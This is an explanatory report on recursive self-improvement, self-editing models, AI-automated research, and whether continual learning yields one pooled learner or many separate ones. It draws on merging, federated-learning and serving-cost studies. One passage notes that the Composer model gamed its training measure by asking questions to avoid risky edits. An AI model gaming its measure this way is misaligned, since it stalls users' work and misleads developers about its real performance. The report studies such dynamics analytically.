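2. It picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
3. That agent studies records of its failures and changes its own code, for example by adding a better tool for editing files.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it still works.

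After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of real software repair tasks, up from 20%. The gains accumulated because each agent inherited its parent's code. Progress tapered off sooner in a comparison run where the original agent wrote all the changes. Better agents were apparently also better at making improvements, which is consistent with a positive φ.

The language model inside the agents never changed, and tools can help a fixed model only so much. The agents also practiced on a benchmark that people had chosen and a computer could grade. In work on a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025), Wenyi Wang, Schmidhuber and colleagues found that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be, so they selected agents by the success of their descendants. A company that always keeps the best-scoring version of its program may therefore discard the version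 that would have had the best descendants.

### Models that rewrite their own weights

There is less evidence that improvements build on each other when they come from changing a model's weights. In SEAL, a 2025 method by Adam Zweiger and colleagues, a model writes its own training material, and it got better at this over two rounds of reinforcement learning. But when the researchers updated the model many times in a row, it gradually lost what it had learned from earlier updates. Google's sleep method is designed to prevent this loss, but its tests have been short.

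Fan and colleagues' eight self-editing sessions don't extend that record, because each began from the original weights. Their accuracy chart never falls, but it shows the best result so far, which can't drop by much, whatever the model does, as long as the checks catch the bad edits. Of the three edits the model submitted, two clearly helped and one made no clear difference.

The edits suggest why a second round might gain less. The model tended to repeat itself until it reached its limit of 16,384 tokens, and such answers counted as wrong. Its best edit raised one setting by 0.5 in 48 of its layers, which, according to the model, makes those layers forget faster and so get stuck less. The last column below shows the share of correct answers divided by the share that finished.

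| Version | Correct | Ran out of tokens | Correct among finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.2% | 33.6% | 86% |
| Edit from session 2 | 61.3% | 28.8% | 86% |
| Edit from session 8 | 63.8% | 26.1% | 86% |

The edited model finished more answers, but the answers it finished were no more likely to be right. The extra ones may have been to harder problems, which would hide a small improvement in reasoning. Finishing more answers could still raise the score, because a quarter of the edited model's answers run out of tokens. If all of those finished and were as accurate as the rest, the score would reach about 86%. To go higher, the model would have to get better at mathematics, which this experiment gives no reason to expect.

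Another part of the experiment shows that extra changes can undo some of the gain from a useful one. The researchers overwrote part of one grid of weights with noise, leaving a copy that solved nothing. The model correctly identified the damaged grid and limited its extreme values, but it also changed 19 other grids, and accuracy recovered to only 33%. When the researchers applied only the change to the damaged grid, accuracy recovered to 55%, close to the original 58.5%. The unnecessary changes therefore lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

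*Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra repaired a small Qwen model for Rikiya Takehi, Omar Khattab and colleagues at MIT by changing 131,072 of its roughly 800 million weights. The model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The fault was again endless repetition, and the edit reduced the share of answers that hit the length limit from 93% to 33.1%. Another small model, Gemma 3 270M, hardly ever repeated itself but made mistakes in arithmetic and algebra. Astra made no significant difference to its mathematics, and the MIT group found no single fault behind the mistakes that an edit could remove.

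This was one repair of one model by another, so no improvements built on earlier ones there either. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026), a follow-up, rules this out by design, because its instructions tell the editing model that it is starting a new experiment with no previous edits or notes. That makes the sessions easier to compare, but it doesn't test what happens over successive rounds.

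Researchers have combined two edits at least once. *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) used ordinary training to repair the same kind of looping in minutes, with 50 of the small model's own answers and changes to as few as 140 weights. Adding this repair at half strength to Astra's edit gave a score of 62.2%, 10 points higher than Astra's edit alone and 15 higher than the repair alone. Both edits acted largely on the same fault, and their combined gain was much less than the sum of their separate gains. The result is useful, but the edits came from different sources, so it is far from showing that a model can keep improving by repeatedly editing itself.

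Edits that teach a model a new skill can also ruin it for the next round of edits. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) describes strong models editing a small one to give it new abilities. For two arithmetic tasks, the strong models built circuits that were correct on every unseen number in the test. For tasks without a general rule, such as naming capitals, they stored the answers one by one, and accuracy on new items was 17% or less.

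The arithmetic circuits made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model does this, roughly as the number of tokens it is choosing between. It rose to 34 after one of these edits and to 752,686 after the other. A model that picked at random from Llama 3's vocabulary would score about 128,000, so the second edited model, though it could do arithmetic, predicted text worse than random guessing would.

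Changes to code have built on each other over many rounds, though the frozen model limits how far they can go. Changes to weights have built on each other over a few rounds when the system trained on new experience, but direct self-editing has not yet been properly tested. Fan and colleagues leave further rounds to future work. They suspect that stronger models will be better at self-editing, because in their experiment the smaller models guessed at changes while the largest one took measurements before editing.

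### AI doing AI research

A company can also use its AI to help design the next model. The equation still applies if *U* stands for research effort. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask how many times AI software doubles in efficiency when total research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, better software increases research effort, so progress accelerates even on a fixed stock of processors if this number is above one and fades if it is below one. In the notation above, the number is λ ÷ (1 − φ), which is above one exactly when φ + λ is.

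Diminishing returns don't necessarily make improvement level off, because the number of automated researchers can grow faster than ideas get harder to find. Eth and Davidson thought that past progress in software was consistent with a ratio above one. The main objection is that researchers also need to run experiments, which require processors, and better software doesn't produce more processors.

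By late 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the last year as in the two years before October 2025. METR ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and attributed much of the speedup to AI.

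METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up is rough. According to Globaia, METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3, and its guess that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up is also very uncertain. If both central figures are right, Anthropic would have moved about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help, instead of twice as fast. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries the full statement of Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. Anthropic withheld the details of what was driving the speed-up.

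A doubling of speed could be the early stage of a self-reinforcing process or a one-time productivity gain from a new tool. Progress has also jumped before for a different reason. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that this roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. To tell these cases apart, METR would need to check whether the pace keeps rising as the models improve.

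AI was also still an assistant in this work. METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that no model has designed and developed its own successor, and that such a model is not inevitable but might come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of such independence, the ability to choose good experiments. In each of eight research tasks, the tested model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran them on a single processor for up to 40 hours. The study compared the model with the best attempt by human experts under the same conditions. A model that needs 20 hours to reach what the expert reached in 40 gets a *compute multiplier* of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got 2.3, with a plausible range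 from 1.15 to 4.37.

The multiplier of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The measure of the quality of their final results showed no acceleration, doubling every 14.6 months throughout. The models became much quicker at reaching an expert's result, but the rate at which they improved on that result did not increase, so a forecast depends largely on which measure the forecaster uses.

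Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas. Every component of 540 submissions by models, and of about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs, already appeared in the published literature. The human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 72% combined known methods, 20% tuned one and 8% modified one. This suggests that 40 hours on these tasks rarely calls for invention, so the results don't establish whether models can only recombine what humans have found or could invent something if they had to.

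Jaffe and Sherburn use a 2026 model of recursive self-improvement by Tom Cunningham and colleagues. In that model, for progress to sustain itself, each additional point on the Epoch index has to raise effective research effort by about 17%. Cunningham and colleagues estimated an increase of only about 9% from the speed-ups that laboratories reported. That estimate counts only the work AI does with its own computing. Jaffe and Sherburn add the benefit of better-chosen experiments, which at the recent rate makes each unit of experimental computing about 16% more productive per point.

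With that addition, progress could sustain itself across most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the returns to better researchers, but only if AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of the money still goes to human researchers, only values in the upper half of the range are high enough, and no value is high enough once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget. The calculation also assumes that skill on small, clearly scored tasks grows as fast as skill in a real laboratory. AI-driven research may therefore be near the threshold for self-sustaining progress, but the estimates are too rough to determine which side it is on.

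There are no comparable estimates of the threshold or the current value for learning from use. Its limits also differ from those of research loops. A laboratory can buy more processors for its experiments, but learning from use needs customers with real work, and the results arrive only when that work is done.

### Does general ability require slow contact with the world?

Some people think the second kind of limit will eventually hold back the first kind of loop. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) expects that AI systems shut in a data center and improving each other against benchmarks would appear to approach superintelligence while mostly getting better at benchmarks. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

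He starts from the claim that models become good at what they practice. For most work, he says, AI companies have nothing for models to practice on. The internet contains enormous amounts of code, which is exactly what a coding model has to produce. It also contains a great deal of writing about running companies and winning elections, but hardly any record of the steps people took to do those things. He compares training on that writing to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

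Reed rejects the standard replies that better algorithms will learn more from less data and that AI can simulate the missing practice. He argues that no gain in sample efficiency helps if the relevant data doesn't exist, and that there is no way to check whether a simulator has a skill right without access to the real thing. He notes that a project's maintainers would reject many of the software repairs that automatic graders accept, including almost half of those accepted on one popular test. He also thinks some of the information can't exist in advance, because customers reveal what they want only by choosing among real offers.

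Composer's habit of asking questions to avoid risky edits fits this account, since it was gaming a measure that its designers thought was sound. METR also cautions that the faster progress it found may apply only to tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, as Reed would predict. But someone who expects a general intelligence explosion would also predict fast progress on graded tasks, so the finding doesn't favour either view. Progress on messy work that the laboratory has no score for would be better evidence.

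TasteVal includes a small experiment of that kind. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the practice scores from the models. Claude Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant, but hiding this information seems to have roughly halved the models' efficiency. In almost every run, the models built their own tests. Opus 4.5 mostly took its tests from its training data, and these tests often predicted the real score poorly. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that might resemble the hidden test.

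This counts against the strong form of Reed's argument, which holds that a system without the true measure has nothing to aim at. The models could guess at the measure, and the stronger one seems to have guessed more sensibly. But the tasks were machine learning problems, which both models knew a lot about. Guessing what a hidden set of test data looks like is much easier than guessing what voters will want in two years.

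Reed considers continual learning as a possible solution, in which automated researchers could design a program that starts out knowing nothing and learns any job within days. He doubts this would work because the researchers would need a wide range of real problems to find out which learning method is best. This part of his argument is weaker, because researchers can hide some of the data they already have and test how quickly a model learns it, as Google's team did with two languages that its models had never studied. A method that does well on hundreds of these hidden subjects might do well on a new one, but it could fail if real jobs differ from all of them in some shared way, such as unclear goals or feedback that comes months late.

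If such a method worked, Reed's point about missing data would be much weaker. There is no record of how a particular shipping firm handles its angriest customers, but the program would create one in its first week there. It would still have to do the work to get the data, as Reed says, but this would not have to be laborious, since people start new jobs without a data set and become useful within months.

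Sample efficiency can't shorten the wait for results. A company can collect experience from a million copies of a program working at once, so it need not be short of examples, but lessons that depend on earlier lessons have to come one after another. In ten years, a program that learns from programmers' reactions every five hours, as Composer did, could go through about 17,500 rounds of improvement, while one that learns from lawsuits that take eleven months to resolve could complete ten.

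## Would there be one learner with many copies, or many separate learners?

A million copies of a program can gather experience at the same time, but one copy's experience helps the others only if the developer can combine what they learn. The copies form one pooled learner if that works well, and become separate lineages if it works badly or customers refuse to share.

### The argument between Patel and Sutskever

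Patel argued for a single learner in a conversation with Ilya Sutskever on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025. Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and of the start-up Safe Superintelligence, had just compared a superintelligence to a very bright 15-year-old who knows little and is eager to learn programming or medicine. Patel answered that instances of one model could learn jobs all over the economy, and that the developer could merge what they had learned. The resulting model could do every job, so it would in effect be superintelligent without having redesigned itself.

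Sutskever thought rapid economic growth was likely but could not say how rapid. A worker that learns quickly speeds things up, but the world is big and its parts move at different speeds. He expected countries with friendlier rules to grow faster. He also thought several such AIs would most likely appear at roughly the same time.

Patel asked why the gains wouldn't all go to the first company with such a learner. Sutskever said that so far, when one company makes an advance, others scramble to produce something similar, and prices fall. He expected companies to specialize after that. One AI might become superb at litigation and another at some other complicated business, each after a huge amount of computing and experience. He thought a rival would rather find its own niche than learn all of that again. Patel objected that one company could put a copy of its learner in every niche. Sutskever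 called this a valid argument but had a strong intuition that it would not happen.

Sutskever's forecast of separate niches rests on an intuition, which is weak support. The niches would last if it is hard for a rival to acquire what a system has learned, or if one model can't hold many specialties as well as separate models can. So the disagreement depends partly on how well developers can merge and copy what programs learn.

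A week later, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) didn't expect a single winner either. He predicted that continual learning would arrive gradually. One laboratory would make a start, its product would show others roughly how the method worked, and they would soon copy and improve it. He noted that earlier, supposedly self-reinforcing advantages, such as having more chatbot users, had done little to reduce competition. On this view there would be several pooled learners, one for each leading developer.

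### How developers can merge what copies learn

The simplest method is to collect everyone's records in one place and train one model on all of them, as Meta did with its chat characters. *Federated learning* avoids moving the records. Each participant trains the shared model on its own data and sends only the weight changes to a central server, which averages them and sends the result back. The cycle then repeats. In *model merging*, developers train copies separately, often for a long time, and combine their weights once at the end.

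The shipping company that predicts delivery times with days = *a* + *bz* illustrates the difference. Air parcels (*z* = 1) take two days and road parcels (*z* = 0) take three. Suppose one copy of the model handles only air parcels, another handles only road parcels, and both start with *a* and *b* at zero.

| Method | a | b | Prediction for air | Prediction for road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy trained on air parcels | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
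| Copy trained on road parcels | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Merging the two copies once | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Federated learning, 20 rounds | 2.97 | −0.92 | 2.05 | 2.97 |
| Training on all the records | 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

The merged model is worse than each copy at that copy's own job. Federated learning also averages the copies, but they restart from the average in every round and correct its errors, so they gradually approach the right answer. Training on all the records reaches that answer without repeated averaging.

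Tests on real models show a similar pattern. *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data* (2026), from Sherpa.ai, a company with its own federated-learning platform, divided public collections of medical and financial questions among five simulated institutions. These are the results for the best medical model:

| Training | First medical test | Second medical test |
|---|---|---|
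| One institution alone (average of five) | 65.9% | 59.3% |
| Federated | 71.4% | 74.2% |
| All data in one place | 74.0% | 76.3% |

Federated learning thus captured most of the benefit of pooling. But the experiment simulated institutions by splitting up one data set, so each had only part of the data and working together was bound to help. Real institutions may have more data of their own and less in common.

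In *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (2026), 24 of 25 centres got a better model from federated training, in which sites train a shared model without pooling their data, than from training alone. The average score rose from 0.845 to 0.872, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and matched the result of pooling the data. The networks were tiny, with two layers of 64 and 32 units. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) describes larger models trained across three institutions. Federated training came fairly close to pooling, but it did not consistently beat a model trained on all of one institution's own records. The researchers attribute this mostly to what a model learns at one institution being of limited use at another, which no method of averaging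 can fix.

Federated learning also protects privacy only partly. The records stay where they are, but Sherpa.ai's researchers point out that the changes in the weights can leak information about the records.

### What goes wrong when developers merge weights

Model merging is attractive because it needs almost no computing. It starts from a *base model* and several *specialists*, which are copies of the base trained for different tasks. The usual formula is

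merged weights = base weights + *c* × average of the specialists' changes,

where *c* sets how strongly the changes apply.

The most optimistic large study is by Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*. They made 10,866 merged models from bases with 0.5 to 72 billion weights and specialists in nine subjects, such as algebra, chemistry and programming. They measured each model's *loss*, which is lower when the model predicts text better. On average the loss followed the formula

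loss = floor + A ÷ (k + b),

where *k* is the number of specialists, and *A* and *b* are constants fitted to the results. If *b* is zero, merging five specialists achieves 80% of the improvement that an unlimited number would bring, and merging ten achieves 90%. Larger models had a lower floor and were easier to merge. The merged models came close to a model trained on all the subjects together.

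The main experiments favoured merging because the researchers trained all the specialists from the same base, with the same settings, and on solutions that all came from one model, DeepSeek-R1. Copies that spend months in different workplaces would have less in common.

Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, got much worse results from a more varied collection. They merged 25 random groups of eight specialists. In two-thirds of the groups, the merged model scored more than 30% below the specialist on at least one task. Only one group's merged model stayed within 10% of the specialists' scores on every task. Changing the merging method made little difference, and some tasks had poor results under every method.

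Some merged models perform far worse than even the base model. In *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) merged a mathematics specialist that solved 84.4% of a set of school problems with a programming specialist that solved 81.8%. The merged model solved 22%. Of the 22 merges they studied, seven were destructive in this way. The other 15 were "harmless", which meant only that the merged model was about as good as the base model or better, so it could still have lost much of what its specialists had learned.

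Lee and colleagues trace the damage to *interference*, which they define as the variance of the specialists' changes at each weight. In the parcel example, the two copies changed *a* by 1 and 3. Their average is 2, so the variance is 1. With *K* specialists and average interference *I*, the expected disturbance to the base model is

c × √(I ÷ K).

All five merges that scored above a threshold on this measure were destructive, but so were two that scored below it. The researchers then fixed the threshold, predicted the outcomes of 14 merges before testing them, and got 12 right.

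Cao and colleagues found almost no link between conflicts in the weights and failed merges. This may be compatible with the result from Lee and colleagues, whose measure rises as the specialists move further from the base. Cao's measures were ratios and angles, which don't depend on that distance.

Distance is a serious problem for a program that keeps learning. Lee and colleagues trained two copies of a model with 1.5 billion weights, one on Japanese web pages and the other on biomedical abstracts. The expected disturbance grew roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens, so four times as much training doubled it. Merging the copies was still harmless after each had trained on a billion tokens, and the trend would have crossed the threshold at about 7.5 billion. When the researchers raised the learning rate fivefold, training on another billion tokens improved both copies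 at their own subjects but ruined the merge. The merged model averaged 35.8% on six general tests, compared with 56.1% for the base model.

*Overtraining* specialist models can make the merged model less accurate, well before merging fails completely. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025), image specialists trained for 2,048 steps were 1.6 percentage points more accurate than ones trained for 256 steps, but with several common merging methods, their merged models were about 3 points less accurate than those made from the 256-step specialists.

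*Will it Merge?* (Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) also reports that models merge better when they were trained on things the base model already knew. This would be a problem for a pooled learner, because the most valuable lessons from a job are the ones the shared model lacks.

Lee and colleagues also offer a repair, which averages the changes and then keeps only the largest, about 0.1% of them in the merge of mathematics and programming. It prevents a collapse largely by discarding what the specialists learned. The merged model averaged 67.8% on the six general tests, almost the same as the base model's 68.0%, but it solved only 30.2% of a set of harder mathematics problems, compared with 53.6% for the mathematics specialist.

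One model may still have room for many specialties despite these failures. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) compares merging specialist translation models with training a single model on four languages together. Merging lost most of the specialists' gains, but the jointly trained model translated about as well as the specialists. A developer with everyone's records therefore has a good way to pool them by training one model on them all, but a developer with only the finished weights often has no good way to combine them.

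Patel describes another route, suggested by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Agents would specialize and earn money, then pass what they learned to a "hive mind" by *distillation*, in which one model learns to answer as another does. This avoids averaging weights. Distillation would still require suitable questions for each specialist, and somebody would have to decide which answer to use when two specialists gave different ones.

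### How much do 100,000 copies learn?

If 100,000 instances each work eight hours a day, together they work 800,000 hours. At 2,000 hours per person per year, that is 400 working years of experience every day.

But much of that experience repeats. If *n* instances have experiences that are all correlated with each other to the same degree, ρ, their *effective number* is

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

A ρ of 0 means that their experiences are unrelated, and a ρ of 1 means that they are identical. If ρ is 0.01, the effective number for 100,000 instances is

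100,000 ÷ (1 + 99,999 × 0.01) ≈ 100.

On this measure, the day's 400 working years are worth about 800 hours of independent experience, or roughly five months of one person's work.

| Instances | Effective number if ρ = 0 | If ρ = 0.001 | If ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 91 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 91 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 909 | 99 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 990 | 100 |

The effective number cannot exceed 1 ÷ ρ, so when ρ is 0.01, even a billion instances would count as no more than 100. The column for ρ = 0 corresponds to the theory of Wang and colleagues, in which the variance of the average change is proportional to 1 ÷ *k*.

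The formula comes from the variance of an average, and its assumptions are strong. It treats each instance's experience as a single noisy estimate of the same quantity, such as how long customers like an answer to be. It also assumes that all the estimates are equally noisy, that every pair is equally correlated, and that the learner simply averages them. The figure of 0.01 is invented.

In his argument to Sutskever, Patel assumes that the instances do different jobs, which changes the result. Suppose the 100,000 instances are spread evenly over 1,000 jobs, with a correlation of 0.01 within a job and none between jobs. Each job then has about 50 effective instances, and the total is about 50,000 instead of 100. The developer would learn far more, though the program would learn nothing about surgery from the instances that do accounting.

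An average also leaves out rare events. If something happens once in a million working days, one worker will probably never see it, but 100,000 instances will together see it about every ten days. One record of it may then be enough to prepare all the copies. But Patel expects the first thousand AI consultants to learn a great deal and the next thousand less, and he wonders whether the millionth would see anything important that the other 999,999 had missed.

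Sutskever also expected diminishing returns from making copies of himself to do research, because people who think differently add more than people who think the same. A pooled learner gives every copy the same weights after each update, which may lead the copies to try similar things and so raise ρ. A developer could counter this by letting copies explore different approaches before pooling the results.

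### What would keep learners separate

Even a developer with a perfect method of merging what the copies learn needs access to their experience. Hospitals, banks and law firms hold records that they are not allowed to share or are unwilling to share. They also do things differently, so a lesson that helps one organization may be a mistake at another.

The start-up Engram is building its business on many separate learners. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Engram's co-founders Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin describe training a separate model for each team, mostly through adapters, on the team's documents and its conversations with agents. They started with teams because teams keep more orderly records than individuals do. In the longer term, they want to give every person a model that is always training, and Biderman imagines hundreds of millions of these models. Lin expects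 many models instead of one because much of what people want a model to learn is private and will never appear in a large laboratory's training data, and because some of it conflicts with what other people want.

In June, Engram (2026) announced $98 million in funding and tests of its models in Microsoft 365, the workspace app Notion and the legal AI platform Harvey. It promises that each customer will own its model's memory and that no model provider will be able to extract it. Notion's co-founder Simon Last said that Engram's models were approaching the quality of the best models on its tasks while using at most a tenth as many tokens. That is promising for efficiency, but it doesn't show that a team's model keeps improving from month to month.

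Engram needs direct access to a model's weights. It could get this by partnering with a developer, but Biderman says access is easiest with *open-weight* models, which anyone can download. Open weights also let a firm or a government train its own copy without asking the original developer or sending anything back.

A developer of a pooled learner may also want separate versions, in which case one company could run many lineages. Jackson and colleagues say that live training suits Cursor's plan to tailor Composer to particular organizations, because the feedback comes from the people who will use the model.

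Rivalry is another barrier, because competing developers have little reason to share their users' records. National governments have even less reason to let a foreign company's model learn from their armies or tax offices. Governments may also want separate systems that can check one another. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, suggest that a labour department's AI could check a company's hiring software for bias, and that a court's AI could check the AI of another branch of government. Such checks would be weaker if all these systems came from one lineage and shared its errors.

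Pooling is still possible, because general lessons, such as how to operate a common program, can go into the shared weights while private ones stay in a firm's adapter. The most likely arrangement is therefore a mixture of a few large pooled learners and many small branches that get most of their ability from a shared model.

Biderman would like workers to be able to take some of the skills their models have learned to their next job, with the old employer's secrets removed. People already do this with what they remember, under confidentiality agreements. This would connect the branches by letting useful habits spread from firm to firm without anyone pooling the records. But someone would first have to separate the skills from the secrets, and the two aren't labelled in a change to the model's weights.

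### How abilities spread between lineages

*Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* (2026), a survey, explains that most ways of merging weights require models that share a base or at least have compatible structures. Rival companies' models usually don't. Distillation still works between them because it needs only text. A developer sends questions to a rival's model, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. If the rival's model gained a skill from millions of hours of work, the developer's model can acquire some of that skill without doing the work.

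In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Reuters reports in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that distillation is common and not itself illegal, but that OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid using it to build competing models. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique. One US official said the US government saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

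People outside the companies can't easily tell which account is right. If the official is right, a lead built on years of experience could shrink quickly once outsiders can query the model, and Sutskever's niches would be hard to defend. If distillation is a minor factor, separate learners are more independent than the accusation suggests.

In distillation, a student model picks up only the skills that the teacher model is queried about, as they stand at that moment. Keeping up with a teacher that learns every day would require querying it repeatedly. A company can also limit access to its best model, and a firm may never let outsiders query its private adapter. So distillation would spread widely useful skills faster than local knowledge.

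Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, debated a similar question on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008. Yudkowsky thought that one small project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world once its AI began to improve itself. Hanson expected progress to come from many projects that traded improvements, as farms and factories had done in earlier periods of rapid growth. He thought no single project would gain a large lead, because each would depend on innovations from the others.

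The answer depended largely on whether AIs could trade what they had learned. Yudkowsky doubted they could, because AIs with different designs would store their knowledge in incompatible forms, and nobody at the time could buy a ready-made piece of knowledge and plug it into an AI. Hanson replied that new technologies often start with many designs and then settle on common standards, which make sharing easier.

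The evidence on merging supports Yudkowsky's doubt about trading knowledge directly. Weights from different designs don't fit together, and merging can ruin even specialists trained from the same base. But Hanson was right that projects would find ways to share. Many developers now build on the same open-weight models, and distillation transfers abilities between models that share no weights. Yudkowsky and Hanson were mainly discussing AIs that redesign themselves. A project with such an AI could still pull ahead if it kept the AI secret, because rivals can't distill a model they can't query.

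### Agents that split and recombine

Evans and colleagues, who work at Google, reject the idea of a single giant mind. They argue that earlier jumps in intelligence came from new ways of organizing groups, such as language, writing and bureaucracy, and they expect the next one to come from billions of people working with an even larger number of AI agents. An agent with a difficult task could already make copies of itself, give each a different part, and combine their results. A copy that got stuck could make copies of its own, and the group could dissolve once the problem was solved.

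They also cite their own research on models that reason at length before answering. These models often produce something like a debate between different points of view, with questions and corrections, although nobody trained them to do so. When the researchers strengthened this conversational style, accuracy rose.

This is good evidence that discussion helps a model reason, but it doesn't count against a pooled learner. A single frozen checkpoint can play every part in the discussion, and a trillion instances of it can cooperate, compete and check each other's work without any of them learning anything lasting. Most of Evans and colleagues' case for many agents would hold whether those agents belonged to one lineage or many.

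The number of lineages would matter if each copy also trained its own weights before rejoining the group. Copies can always exchange answers, but the results of Lee and colleagues suggest that copies that train apart for long enough can no longer safely average their weights. They would have to recombine often, while they were still similar, or else keep their records and train on them together, or teach each other through text, as separate lineages do.

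## What would many separate learners cost, and could they pay their way?

Copies of a model that train separately for a long time have to stay separate, so each needs its own storage, updates and tests. The cost of a million such learners depends mostly on how much of the model they still share.

### Why a shared model is cheap to run

To write one token, a chip has to move the model's weights from its memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. When only one person is using the model, moving the weights takes longer than the arithmetic. But the chip can read the weights once and write the next token for many people at the same time.

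Suppose a model has a trillion weights of one byte each, which makes one terabyte, and a group of eight chips reads them at 50 terabytes a second. One reading takes a fiftieth of a second, so a single user gets 50 tokens a second. If 100 people share each reading, every one of them gets 50. SemiAnalysis' *Cost per million tokens* gives a formula for the cost:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost × 1,000,000 ÷ (3,600 × tokens per second).

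At an assumed $3 an hour for each chip, the group costs $24 an hour.

| Users sharing each reading | Tokens per second in total | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | $133 |
| 10 | 500 | $13.30 |
| 100 | 5,000 | $1.33 |

The saving from batching is limited because the chips must read each user's key-value cache separately, and because a large enough batch fully occupies the arithmetic circuits.

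Many large models use only some of their weights for each token. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 uses 32 billion of its 1.04 trillion weights at a time, and lists prices of $0.50 per million tokens read and $2.50 per million written. Using fewer weights per token reduces computation but not the memory the model needs, so a private copy would still occupy a whole group of chips.

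### A million copies or a million adapters

If every learner changes all of its weights, each one needs its own one-terabyte copy of the model, and a million learners need a million terabytes of storage (one exabyte). If each learner is instead an adapter with 0.1% as many weights as the shared model, it takes up one gigabyte, and a million of them need about a thousand terabytes (one petabyte).

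| Separate learners | Full copies | One shared model plus adapters |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 petabyte | 2 terabytes |
| 1 million | 1 exabyte | 1 petabyte |
| 1 billion | 1,000 exabytes | 1 exabyte |

Even if every learner were a full copy, disk space would cost only $50 per learner, or $50 million for an exabyte at $50 per terabyte. The larger expense is the chips' own memory, which must hold a model while it runs. A firm that kept a private trillion-weight copy loaded on eight chips all year would pay about $210,000 at the prices assumed above, even if only one employee used it.

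The firm could load its copy only when somebody needed it. But at 10 gigabytes a second, loading a one-terabyte copy takes 100 seconds, while loading a one-gigabyte adapter takes a tenth of a second.

Many adapters can also run in the same batch. *InfiniLoRA* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the server does the large calculation with the shared weights once for the whole batch, then adds each user's small correction separately. The systems Punica and S-LoRA had made this practical by 2024. According to the survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), companies now deploy thousands of specialized models as adapters on one shared model. Among the newer systems the survey covers, Compress-then-Serve shrinks thousands of adapters to fit in a server's ordinary memory, and Predictive-LoRA predicts which adapters users will need next and loads them in advance.

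Thousands of adapters are still far fewer than a million, and adapters differ in size and in how often they are used. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) reports that a few popular adapters get most of the use and that mixing adapters of different sizes can slow responses for everyone. The system it proposes moves adapters between machines as demand changes. Almost all personal adapters would instead be idle at any moment, which would put less load on the chips but require more frequent loading.

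A learner's owner, such as a law firm, may also want proof that the server is running the approved model with the firm's own adapter. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) argues that serving systems built for speed don't provide this proof. Some systems also save memory by sharing cached text between customers, and *LLMs in Cloud* warns that this can leak one customer's prompts to another.

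A separate learner could also be a smaller model. Federico Cassano told Sequoia Capital that a model's weights have limited capacity, like a storage drive, and that Cursor wanted to use all of it for software engineering. On one set of programming tasks, Cursor's Composer 2.5 cost $0.44 per task and Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest setting cost $4.14. Composer's size suits a company with many users, but a firm with one narrow job might need only a far smaller model of its own.

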